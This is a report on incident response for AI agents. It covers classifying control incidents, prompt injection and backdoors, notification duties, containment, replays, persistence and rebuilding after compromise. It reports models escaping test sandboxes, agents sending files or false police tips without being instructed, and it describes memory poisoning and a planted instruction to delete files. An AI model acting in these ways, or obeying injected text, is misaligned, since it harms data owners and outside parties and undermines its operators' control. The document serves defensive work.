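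Good isolation can fail as well. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it also raised its overall assessment of catastrophic risk from its models' behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

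| Case | What the test setup allowed | Safeguard for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | Internet access that the testers didn't know about | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run, and cancel the run if it works |
| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Open internet access with some safeguards off | Permit only listed addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors |
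| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Filling in real web forms, which the instructions didn't rule out | Block submissions to outside sites in software |
| Mythos 5.1's sandbox | Files within reach of a flaw in the sandbox | Use a machine that holds nothing else, and discard it after the run |

The US agencies recommend strict lists of permitted addresses, a monitored gateway and machines used only once. National Law Review reports that they tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies also want a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts, and they want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before it starts or resumes.

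Most firms will test much weaker agents, but a test of the example assistant could still go wrong. If the red team used the real mail system, the assistant might forward a hostile test message to a customer, whose own assistant could read it. Test messages left in shared mailboxes or in the assistant's memory could take effect weeks after the test ended. The team should therefore label every planted item with a hidden identifier, record where it put each one, and search for that identifier before closing the test. Someone outside the red team should watch the gateway during the test and have the authority to stop it.

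### When an AI system may do the red-teaming

Automated attackers are useful because they can make hundreds of attempts on every scenario, as Shade does, but they are also agents told to break into systems. The US agencies advise operators to red-team their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on those controls. However, according to The Vanguard USA, which quotes the document, the agencies allow AI systems to do this only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems".

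The rule is about what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, so a prompt telling it to stay within scope isn't enough. A tester has to show that the network, the accounts and the machine would prevent the harm. But the rule protects only critical systems, which seems too narrow. A small company's web server or a police tip line may not count as critical, and its owner never agreed to take part in the test. A firm can reasonably adopt a stricter rule that an attacking agent must have no route to any system the firm doesn't own.

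The example firm can get most of the benefit with much less risk by using one system to write the attacks and another to deliver them. An AI model with no tools or internet access, which can therefore only produce text, writes several hundred hostile emails. Ordinary software puts them into the isolated assistant's mailbox one at a time, records what happens, and returns the result to the model so that it can write better ones.

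## Deciding what kind of incident it is and whom to tell

In a real incident, nobody knows at first why the assistant sent a file. The responder should start by asking whose instruction, if any, it followed, because the answer determines what to look for and who needs a warning. If the instruction came from a stranger's email, other mailboxes may hold the same email. If the model has a hidden trigger, everyone who uses that model has the same problem. If nobody gave an instruction, there may be no hostile text to remove, and the assistant could do the same thing again.

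### The October 2026 definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Uninstructed actions are those that neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

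Suppose the assistant decides, unprompted, to send the supplier file to an outsider. If the mail server refuses the recipient, the event is probably a near-miss, because the control worked. If the message goes out, the event is a control incident. The firm doesn't need to have a written rule against sending that file, because the definition includes implicit limits as well as explicit ones.

The agencies distinguish this kind of incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without authorisation. A control incident can also be unrelated to computer security, as when an agent makes an unapproved payment or moves machinery it should have left alone.

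Actions caused by prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary supplied the direction. The agencies say only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves mixed cases open. For example, suppose an attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to mail out the supplier file. The mail server blocks the message, and the assistant then uploads the file to a public website. The attacker wanted the file but didn't direct the upload, so a responder should record the attempted email and the upload as two actions and classify each one.

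The definition also has a gap for instructions that third parties send in good faith. If a supplier emails, "please send the latest account list to our auditor", and the assistant does so, the instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversary. Read literally, the definition therefore treats the action as uninstructed, even though the assistant did what the email told it to do. The agencies also don't define "significant". They ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores to future work.

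### Questions for the responder

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant act, or did someone else use its account or key? | Tool calls, login records, the model provider's usage records for each key | If someone else did, treat it as stolen credentials |
| Did the firm ask for the action? | The employee's request, the developer's instructions, any approval | If so, the fault lies in the request or the firm's own rules |
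| Did outside text ask for it? | Fetched messages and documents, tool descriptions, stored memories | If the text was hostile, it is prompt injection |
| Did someone alter the model? | Exact version, file hash, tests on another model | If someone did so on purpose, it is a backdoor |
| If none of these, did the action break a limit? | The firm's policies and the purpose of the task | If the breach was significant, it is a control incident |
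| Whatever the cause, what was harmed, and whose was it? | Logs of the mail server and other receiving systems | This decides most duties to notify |

Four invented events at the example firm show how the questions work:

- **Injected mail.** A stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant sends the supplier file to the stranger. The fetched text answers the third question. This is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident.
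- **Backdoored model.** The firm runs an open-weight model that someone has trained to send out financial files whenever it reads a certain phrase. The phrase appears in an email that asks for nothing. This too is a cybersecurity incident, but the evidence is in the model's behaviour and not in any instruction that an analyst could read.
- **Uninstructed act.** A supplier complains by email that a payment went to the wrong account. The employee has asked only for a summary, but the assistant sends the supplier the whole file, apparently to be helpful. This is a control incident. It is also a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, because confidential information left the firm without authority.
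- **Stolen key.** Malware on a laptop copies the firm's model key and uses it to request commands. The assistant did nothing, and the model answered the request it received. The provider's usage records show calls that match no session in the firm's own log. This is an ordinary cybersecurity incident in which the attacker used a model.

### What the first hours can't show

The stolen key is the easiest of the four events to recognise, if the assistant has its own key and the provider shares its usage records promptly. The other three look alike at first, because in each the mail server shows only a valid account sending a file to an outside address.

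Replaying the session can show whether the suspect email affected the assistant's behaviour, but not what kind of incident it was. Suppose the team runs the session 20 times with the email and 20 times without, and the assistant sends the file in six of the runs with the email and none of the others. If the email made no difference, all six would occur in the runs with the email only about 1 per cent of the time, so the email mattered. But removing it would also stop a backdoored model whose trigger was in the email, or an overhelpful assistant that was reacting to the complaint.

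Someone has to read the email to see whether it contains an instruction. If it does, prompt injection is the likely cause, although the author may not have intended an attack. If it doesn't, the team can run the same session on an unrelated model. A backdoor is less likely if that model behaves similarly, but a difference proves little because models vary in how readily they act without being asked. These tests all require a complete log of what the assistant read.

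Until the cause is clear, the firm should guard against every cause it can't rule out. It should search other mailboxes for the suspect text, treat the assistant's credentials as exposed, and not assume that deleting the email makes the assistant safe to use. An unnecessary search wastes a few hours, but wrongly assuming that the assistant acted alone leaves the hostile email where a colleague's assistant can read it. The firm should tell outsiders that it hasn't established the cause, rather than that it has found no sign of an attack, which will sound like a finding even if nobody has read the email yet.

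### Competing categories

The four events would be classified differently under other official definitions. NSA (2026), in its press release on the October document, describes control incidents as significant actions by agents with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". An injected mail fits that wording because the employee never intended to send the file. A firm that relied on the press release would therefore report the mail as a control incident, even though the document itself excludes it.

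The working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident in CISA's January 2025 AI playbook is based on harm. It covers events that, without lawful authority, jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information on any of them. Nelson links this definition to cases where AI is the victim or target, and lists the use of AI for deception, such as more convincing phishing, as a different role.

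A scheme from In-Q-Tel (2026), first published in a 2021 white paper, divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error.

| Event | October control incident? | NSA press release wording? | CISA's 2025 definition? | In-Q-Tel's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected mail | No | Yes | Yes | Intentional |
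| Backdoored model | No | Yes | Yes | Intentional |
| Uninstructed act | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the file lost its confidentiality | Unintentional |
| Stolen key | No | No | Perhaps, if the theft counts as a breach of the AI system | Intentional |

The entries apply each definition to the invented events, and a reader could reasonably dispute the two uncertain ones. In-Q-Tel's division is the easiest to use but the least informative, since it puts three events that need different repairs under one heading. CISA's definition is better for deciding quickly that something is serious, because a responder can apply it without knowing the cause. The October definition is more useful later, when the firm has to decide whether to look for an attacker or change what the agent may do.

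NIST may eventually combine the two approaches. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its incident-response guide for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The stolen key could fall under either part. For now, a firm should record its answers to the six questions and base each label on them, so that its old records remain useful if the terminology changes.

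### The objection about outside victims

The Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar, objects that the October document neglects the people agents harm. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The organisations hit between July and October included Hugging Face, Services Australia and a security vendor, and he says none of them was doing either at the time. He also objects that the document's definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoors, which companies that only use agents have good reason to fear.

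He is right about the audience, but the definition covers control incidents whether or not they affect an external party. The practices also call for operators to open a channel for outsiders to report problems and to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised. They don't include advice for the organisation that receives the notice.

There are decent reasons for the narrow scope. The document responds to the summer's escapes from test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the AI companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of these escapes. CISA says the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Only the operators of those agents can shut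 them down or preserve their weights. Including prompt injection would also make it harder to count how often agents exceed their limits without an attacker.

A victim of a break-in can use existing guidance for intrusions. The executive partly agrees, advising victims to report the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. That advice works for Services Australia, whose server an agent broke into, but less well for the Philadelphia police, who received a false murder tip through a web form that was working normally. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says later phases of NIST's work may cover agentic AI, which could narrow this gap but doesn't guarantee guidance for outsiders.

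### Telling affected parties and providers

People who can still prevent harm should hear first, even if the cause is unknown.

| Event | Whom to tell early | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Injected mail | The suppliers in the file; the assistant's vendor | Watch for payment fraud; look for the same text at other customers |
| Backdoored model | The suppliers; the model's publisher and the site that hosts it | Withdraw the file and warn others who downloaded it |
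| Uninstructed act | The recipient; the other suppliers; the vendor and the model provider | Delete the file; check whether the model does this elsewhere |
| Stolen key | The model provider | Cancel the key and say what it was used to request |

The October practices recommend notifying every party whose system an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its final target. National Law Review adds that operators should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. Those responders need the times with a time zone, the source addresses, the accounts used and the actions taken, because a statement that "an agent accessed your system" gives them little to search for.

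A report to a provider should include the session identifier, the exact model version and the text that preceded the action. The firm should send hostile text as a clearly labelled attachment, because the provider may sort incoming reports with AI tools that could also read the instructions in it. The firm should also remove any customer details the provider doesn't need.

These exchanges are slow if nobody has agreed on them beforehand. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as an area that still needs work. The example firm can at least write a notification deadline and a named contact into its contract with the assistant's vendor. It should also publish a security address that someone reads every day, because a warning sent to an unwatched inbox delays the response, as Services Australia found.

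### What the law requires now

Reporting formally to an authority and sharing lessons voluntarily serve different purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and reporting as formally notifying a designated body of a qualifying incident. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) also covers communication with regulators separately from sharing with the wider community. A firm should deal with its legal duties first, because those have deadlines.

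| Rule | Who must report | What the rule requires | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk; tell the people affected if the risk is high | Yes |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | For a significant incident, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
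| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe incident affecting its security | Yes, since September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of those systems | Report serious incidents | The high-risk rules don't apply yet |
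| US federal reporting rules | Federal civilian agencies | Report incidents to CISA | Yes |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule will define | Report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours | No, as of 11 November 2026 |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material | Yes |
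| US state breach laws | Organisations holding residents' personal data | Notify the people affected, and often a state official; definitions and deadlines vary | Yes |

The GDPR is the most likely of these to apply to the example firm in Europe. If the supplier file lists sole traders, their account details are personal data. The regulation covers accidental disclosure as well as attacks, so the injected mail, the backdoored model and the uninstructed act could all require a report. The firm can file before it knows the cause and add details later. If a vendor processes the data on the firm's behalf, it must tell the firm about any breach without undue delay, whatever the contract says. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. A firm should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that the change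 is law.

The AI Act adds few obligations here because the example firm uses a general-purpose model but doesn't provide one, and an assistant that summarises mail wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

In the US, CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is not yet in force, and assuming that it is would be the most common mistake. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 11 November, with its final terms and effective date unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reports that, for now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours,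 but it is only a proposal.

Some US reporting duties apply specifically to AI developers. California requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's categories require actual physical harm or a catastrophe, so a leaked file or a false police tip would probably not qualify.

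### Voluntary reports

The October practices create no legal duty. They advise organisations to meet their legal obligations first, then share control incidents and near-misses with two government centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. They also recommend informing the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

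The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. This isn't a legal ruling, but it gives a firm a reason to record why it departed from any of them. The article also notes that the document setting out the practices doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, so a firm may want to involve counsel before it writes an after-action report.

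For an attack such as the injected mail or the stolen key, CISA's general form is a better place to start. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that organisations can file without signing in, and that CISA estimates it takes 30 minutes to gather the information and complete the form. In the version released in November, filers indicate whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This lets CISA link reports from different victims of the same campaign. Information submitted voluntarily can qualify for protection from public disclosure.

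The stolen key fits the form well because the theft began with malware. The injected mail is harder to place because it tricked a model rather than a person. An assistant that acts on its own fits none of the four options well. Whichever option the firm chooses, it should state in the description that an AI agent took the action, which account the agent used, and whether anyone is known to have instructed it.

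## Containing, investigating and restoring

The assistant may be sending another file while someone fills in the incident report, so containment has to start before anyone knows the cause. The order of the steps matters because careless containment can destroy evidence of the cause or damage systems that depend on the assistant.

### Six steps for the example assistant

Suppose the firm runs the assistant's software on its own server and rents the model from a provider. At 9.40 an alert tells the analyst on duty about the 9.12 message. A reasonable order of work would be:

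1. Revoke the assistant's credentials. The analyst disables its account and cancels every token issued to it, including refresh tokens, which can obtain new access without another login.
2. Cut its outbound access. The firewall blocks every connection from the server except the one to the log store.
3. Disable its tools, in case somebody overlooked a token or a connection.
4. Freeze its queues. New mail and scheduled jobs wait, and nobody deletes them.
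5. Copy its memory, document index, settings and current session.
6. Stop the process.

Revocation comes first because a token works for whoever holds it. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes the August 2025 theft of tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records. The attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched the data for further credentials. Switching off the chat agent would have left the stolen tokens valid. The firm also has to replace any passwords or keys in files the assistant sent out, because attackers may search those files as they did the Drift data.

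Revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the login system whether it has been revoked, so a token issued for an hour may keep working until the hour is up. Cutting the server's outbound access stops the assistant from using the token in the meantime, but it doesn't stop a thief using the same token from another computer. To stop the thief, the firm has to end the account's open sessions in the mail system.

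Killing the process before disabling the tools can fail in several ways. Any copied token still works. Many servers restart a stopped program automatically, and the assistant may then fetch the same hostile message from its queue and act on it again. The text the model was working from may exist only in the server's memory and be lost when the process ends. An abrupt stop can also leave a job half done. Saul reports that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work, and that improvised containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. If responders disable the tools first, the job fails at its next tool call, and the log shows where it stopped.

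The Coalition for Secure AI advises collecting evidence even earlier, by taking forensic copies before containment. That would be a mistake here if copying takes more than a moment, because the assistant could keep sending files in the meantime. Revoking a token doesn't alter the memory or the document index, so the firm loses little by copying them afterwards. If the server can take an automatic snapshot when an alert fires, the firm doesn't have to choose which to do first.

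Speed should come before evidence when the harm is continuing and irreversible, such as when an agent is paying out money, deleting records or sending hostile text to other agents. If the analyst can stop the process in ten seconds but needs ten minutes to find the right tokens to revoke, the analyst should stop the process first, then revoke the tokens and check that nothing has restarted it. In the 9.12 case, an assistant that sent one file a minute would send ten more while the analyst looked for the tokens, and keeping a copy of its memory doesn't justify that loss.

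If a vendor hosts the assistant, the firm can usually withdraw the assistant's access to the firm's mail and documents by itself, but it needs the vendor to copy the assistant's memory and stop its process. Withdrawing access is still the most useful step.

### Permission to act before the incident

The technical steps may take minutes, but getting permission can take much longer. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says alerts can arrive in seconds but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the security firm Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

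CISA addressed this delay in an alert on 30 November 2026. It urged organisations to designate people with authority to contain an attack, practise their response plans, and ensure security teams can collect and preserve evidence quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, writes that the agency urged "advance authorization". The alert covers frameworks such as ARTEX, which attackers use against a firm from outside, not a firm's own assistant obeying a stranger's email. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks but gave no count. The advice on authority also applies to the assistant because in both cases the delay arises when the person who sees the warning isn't allowed to act on it.

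A draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reaches a similar conclusion. It draws partly on a private meeting with more than 800 security chiefs. Attackers had already used these frameworks to compromise some of their organisations. According to Help Net Security, the gaps the briefing lists as hardest to close include approval chains that require human sign-off and response teams that are organised for one incident but now face attacks at several sites at once.

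Saul recommends a decision tree for each component. It sets out what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, what each would cost, and who has the authority to accept that cost. For the example assistant, the result might be:

| Step | Who may take it without asking | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend sending in one session | Software | One employee sends a message by hand |
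| Revoke the assistant's tokens and cut its outbound access | The analyst on duty | Nobody gets summaries until someone restores access |
| Disconnect the document index | The incident commander | Other applications that search the index stop working |

The rows depend on each step's cost to the business, because a technically small step can be expensive. In Saul's example, isolating a store of document data also takes down a production system. Restoring the assistant should need more approval than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, which is worse than the time lost to a mistaken stop.

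Deciding how much to leave to software is harder. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security firm Appgate argues that people who investigate each alert and then intervene may be too slow to prevent a theft. His company is developing a kill switch to quarantine any agent that departs from its normal behaviour. According to the article, organisations could keep a person in charge of mission-critical systems so that false alarms don't cause shutdowns.

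In the earlier example of a detector combined with an unusual tool call, even the favourable case produced 50 false alerts a day and about eight real ones. A kill switch triggered by that rule would shut down the whole assistant more than 50 times a day. If the alert only suspended sending in the session that triggered it, about 50 employees a day would have to approve a message or send it themselves. Software can therefore reasonably take this narrow, reversible step automatically and leave wider ones to the analyst.

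### Containment for different designs

An application that only answers questions needs different measures from one that can send mail. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts its containment advice by architecture:

| Design | The coalition's steps | What the example firm should add |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Check inputs, lower the temperature, filter content | Stop answers from loading outside images or links |
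| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Copy the memory and history before erasing them |
| Model with document search | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns | Remove extracts already stored in the index |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess privileges | Revoke tokens, which work without the agent |
| Agent with document search | Combine these steps and secure the interfaces | Contain every part before restarting any of them |

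The example assistant belongs in the last row. The division helps the responder find the part that can still do harm. Resetting an agent's memory leaves its token valid, for example, and looking for tools to disable wastes time if a chatbot has none.

The coalition's table recommends purging the conversation history, but elsewhere in the framework the coalition asks responders to contain the incident without destroying evidence. These recommendations conflict because the history contains the text that an investigator most needs. A responder in a hurry who follows only the table could erase the hostile message before anyone has read it.

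The coalition also lists emergency prompt filters and rate limits as short-term measures. Both can give responders time, but a reworded message will pass the filter, and a single file sent within the rate limit may do the harm.

### Whether lowering the temperature helps

The coalition suggests reducing the temperature of a plain model but gives no evidence that this contains an attack. Temperature controls how much a model's choice of words varies. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the most likely token even more likely but doesn't make the model better at recognising an attacker's instruction.

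As a simplified example, suppose a model summarising a hostile email makes a single choice between obeying the email and continuing the summary. Halving the temperature squares the odds of obeying, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16.

| Chance of obeying at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

Lowering the temperature makes a weak injection less likely to work and a strong one more likely to. An attacker who can try different wordings will look for one that works more than half the time, and a low temperature then helps the attacker. A real answer involves hundreds of choices, so the figures won't be this neat, but there is no general reason to expect a lower temperature to help the defender.

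A lower temperature can also mislead the investigation. If the firm reduced it to 0.5 during containment and then replayed an attack that had worked 20 per cent of the time, the attack would succeed in only about 6 per cent of replays. The team would need 50 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The replays should therefore use the settings from the day of the incident. For containment, the firm would do better to remove the permission to send.

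### Replaying an incident that doesn't always happen

A replay gives an isolated copy of the assistant the text from the original session and records what the copy does. The copy's tools should be stand-ins that log each call and return the saved results, so that nothing leaves the test machine. If the copy makes a call that the original never made, there is no saved result to return, and from then on the team is watching a new session. The clearest measure is whether the copy asks to open or send the supplier file.

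If replays are independent, the red team's formula for repeated attempts also gives the number needed to reproduce an attack. For an injection that works in 20 per cent of replays, investigators need at least 14 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

| How often the injection works | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 14 replays all look clean |
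|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.006% |
| 20% | 14 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 49% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% |

The investigator doesn't know beforehand how often the message triggers the action. Fourteen clean replays are good evidence against a rate of 20 per cent or more, but only weak evidence against a rate of 5 per cent. Suppose the investigator starts by thinking it equally likely that message 8809 caused the action and that it was harmless. If the message works 20 per cent of the time, five clean replays still leave a one in four chance that it was responsible, and 14 leave about 4 per cent. If it works only 2 per cent of the time, 14 clean replays lower the chance only from 50 to 43 per cent.

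A replay may also be clean because the copy lacks a stored memory, a tool description or the model version used in the original session. A hostile instruction may take effect only on a certain date or after a certain remark. The replays may also not be independent. If the provider or the firm's own software returns a saved answer to a repeated request, 14 replays provide no more evidence than one.

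A replay is evidence only about the cause of the incident, not about whether it happened. The mail server's record of the 9.12 message remains true even if the assistant doesn't send the file again. If the replay does reproduce the action, it shows that this text can produce it, but another text in the session might produce it too. The team can test this by removing one message at a time.

### Where the attack may still be

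Deleting the hostile email is rarely enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that removing the email leaves any memory it has already planted, and that replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place. Investigators have to search everything the assistant reads when it starts and everything that acts on its behalf while it is off.

| Place | How the attack can return | What to check |
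|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes, calendars and shared documents | The assistant fetches the hostile text again | Copies, including forwarded and deleted items |
| Memory | The assistant's software adds a stored rule to later conversations | Entries written since the hostile text arrived, and the source of each |
| Document index | A search returns a stored extract after someone has deleted the original | Extracts whose source has gone or changed |
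| Skills and instruction files | The agent loads them for its next job | Hashes, against the firm's list of agents |
| Configuration files | A command runs when a program starts or a folder opens | Startup commands, tool servers and proxy addresses |
| App grants | An outside application keeps its own access to a mailbox | Applications that anyone has authorised since the compromise |
| Webhooks and forwarding rules | A service automatically sends new messages or events to an outside address | The destination of every rule |
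| Queues and scheduled jobs | The same job runs again after the restart | Jobs that the assistant's account created |
| Training data | The next version of the model learns from the hostile text | Whether the firm trains on past conversations |

A text search of the assistant's memory can miss a rule that came from the email, because the stored rule may share no phrase with it. Agents can save memories when asked to, but some also save them when they summarize a long conversation or turn a finished job into a procedure for next time, and either step can change the wording. The team has to find entries by date and source, then read what each would make the assistant do.

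Planting such an entry can be easy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which hostile documents and webpages caused assistants to save false memories in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts on one model. When the assistant later retrieved the memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. The overall success rate depended strongly on the model and the software managing its memory, so a firm can't apply these figures to its own assistant.

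Mini Shai-Hulud, an attack that compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026, used configuration files this way. It added a startup command to the settings of the coding agent Claude Code and a task to the settings of the Visual Studio Code editor. Both ran before the programmer typed anything, collected credentials again and searched the computer for other projects in which to leave the same settings. Clearing the agent's conversation history and replacing its model would have removed neither. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises inspecting and rebuilding startup files, project settings, editor tasks, skills, plugins and any configuration that synchronises between machines. Synchronisation deserves early attention because it can copy the bad settings back onto a machine that the team has just cleaned.

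An app grant often survives a password change, because the outside application holds its own token. A webhook or mail-forwarding rule needs no login once it exists, so it can keep sending out messages while the assistant is switched off. The example assistant isn't permitted to create any of these, but a more powerful agent might be, and an employee might approve an outside application by following a link in one of the assistant's summaries. The firm should therefore check the accounts of employees who used the assistant as well as the assistant's own.

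### Rebuilding from known-good copies

Cleaning the old assistant in place works only if the team finds every trace of the compromise. Rebuilding it from copies that predate the compromise is safer, provided the team knows when the compromise began. If the hostile message arrived 30 days before the assistant acted on it, restoring last night's backup will bring it back. The team should choose a copy from before the earliest trace it has found and add later material only after checking it. For a mail assistant, starting with an empty memory is simpler, and employees would have to do little more than state their preferences again.

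Before restoring an official release, the team has to check whether the publisher has withdrawn that version, as well as whether the file's hash matches the publisher's. In July 2025, an attacker used a build credential with excessive permissions to put an instruction into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer extension for programmers. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running. It revoked the credential and released version 1.85.0. A firm that restored the official 1.84.0 that month would have reinstalled the malicious instruction, even though the file's hash would have matched the publisher's.

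For the example firm, the rebuild could go like this:

1. Correct the permission that made the attack harmful, for example by limiting the assistant to approved recipients.
2. Install the software, skills and instruction files on a new server, using the versions and hashes in the firm's list.
3. Build a new document index from documents that the team has checked.
4. Go through the frozen queue and release only the jobs that employees still need.
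5. Issue new credentials, and confirm that the old ones fail.
6. Replay the attack, and run a set of ordinary tasks to see whether the assistant still does its job.

The fourth step is easy to forget under pressure to restore service. The queue may hold more copies of the hostile message, and releasing it all at once would deliver them to the rebuilt assistant. If the team can't rule out a backdoor in the model, the second step has to use a model from a different publisher, because reinstalling the same weights would reinstall any backdoor.

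Backups have to be kept where the assistant can't access them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an agent or credential with access to the recovery system could damage backups or restore contaminated data, and that compromised agents could reinfect rebuilt ones.

Reinfection can continue even if each kind of agent spreads the hostile text poorly among its own kind. Suppose that each compromised mail assistant compromises an average of 0.5 other mail assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and that each compromised coding agent compromises 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 mail assistants. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but each compromised agent leads to 1.1 others in total, so the number grows. In the paper's similar case with two classes of agent, the growth factor is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what they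 store lowers it to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the risk in a real firm. Because one kind of agent can reinfect another, the firm should contain all the agents that can write to one another before it rebuilds any of them.

### Checks before restart

The US agencies' October 2026 practices call for operators to confirm that the containment layers work before they restart an agent. As The Vanguard USA reports, these include monitors, logging, the list of permitted outside addresses and the shutdown mechanism. The checks suit an office assistant equally well, and the example firm can reuse some of its red team's tests for them:

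| Layer | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | A script sends a decoy file through the mail tool | The person on duty receives an alert |
| Logging | Run one summary and look up its session | The log holds the fetched text and every tool call |
| Permitted addresses | Try to reach an address that isn't on the list | The connection fails, and the log records the attempt |
| Shutdown | Revoke a test token in the middle of a task | The next tool call fails within the time the firm has set |
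| Response to a monitor failure | Cut the log feed | The assistant stops, or someone stops it |

These five tests show whether the firm could contain another incident, but an assistant with a poisoned memory could pass all of them. To check whether the assistant is clean, the firm also needs the search for persistence and the replays.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring during recovery and leadership approval at the main stages. A phased restart helps the team find rare faults while few people depend on the assistant. Suppose a remaining fault causes harm in one task in 500, and the monitors catch it each time. If 20 employees each give the rebuilt assistant 20 tasks a day, the team has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing the fault on the first day and 96 per cent within four days, but a one-afternoon trial would probably miss it.

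The firm doesn't have to restore everything. Roth argues that firms should have a good reason for keeping each feature, long-lived credential and vendor connection, because attackers' agents can now feasibly examine all of them. After an incident, the firm knows how its staff managed without the assistant. It can first restore the assistant's ability to read mail, then restore its ability to send mail only if employees missed that feature.

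### How well AI agents investigate

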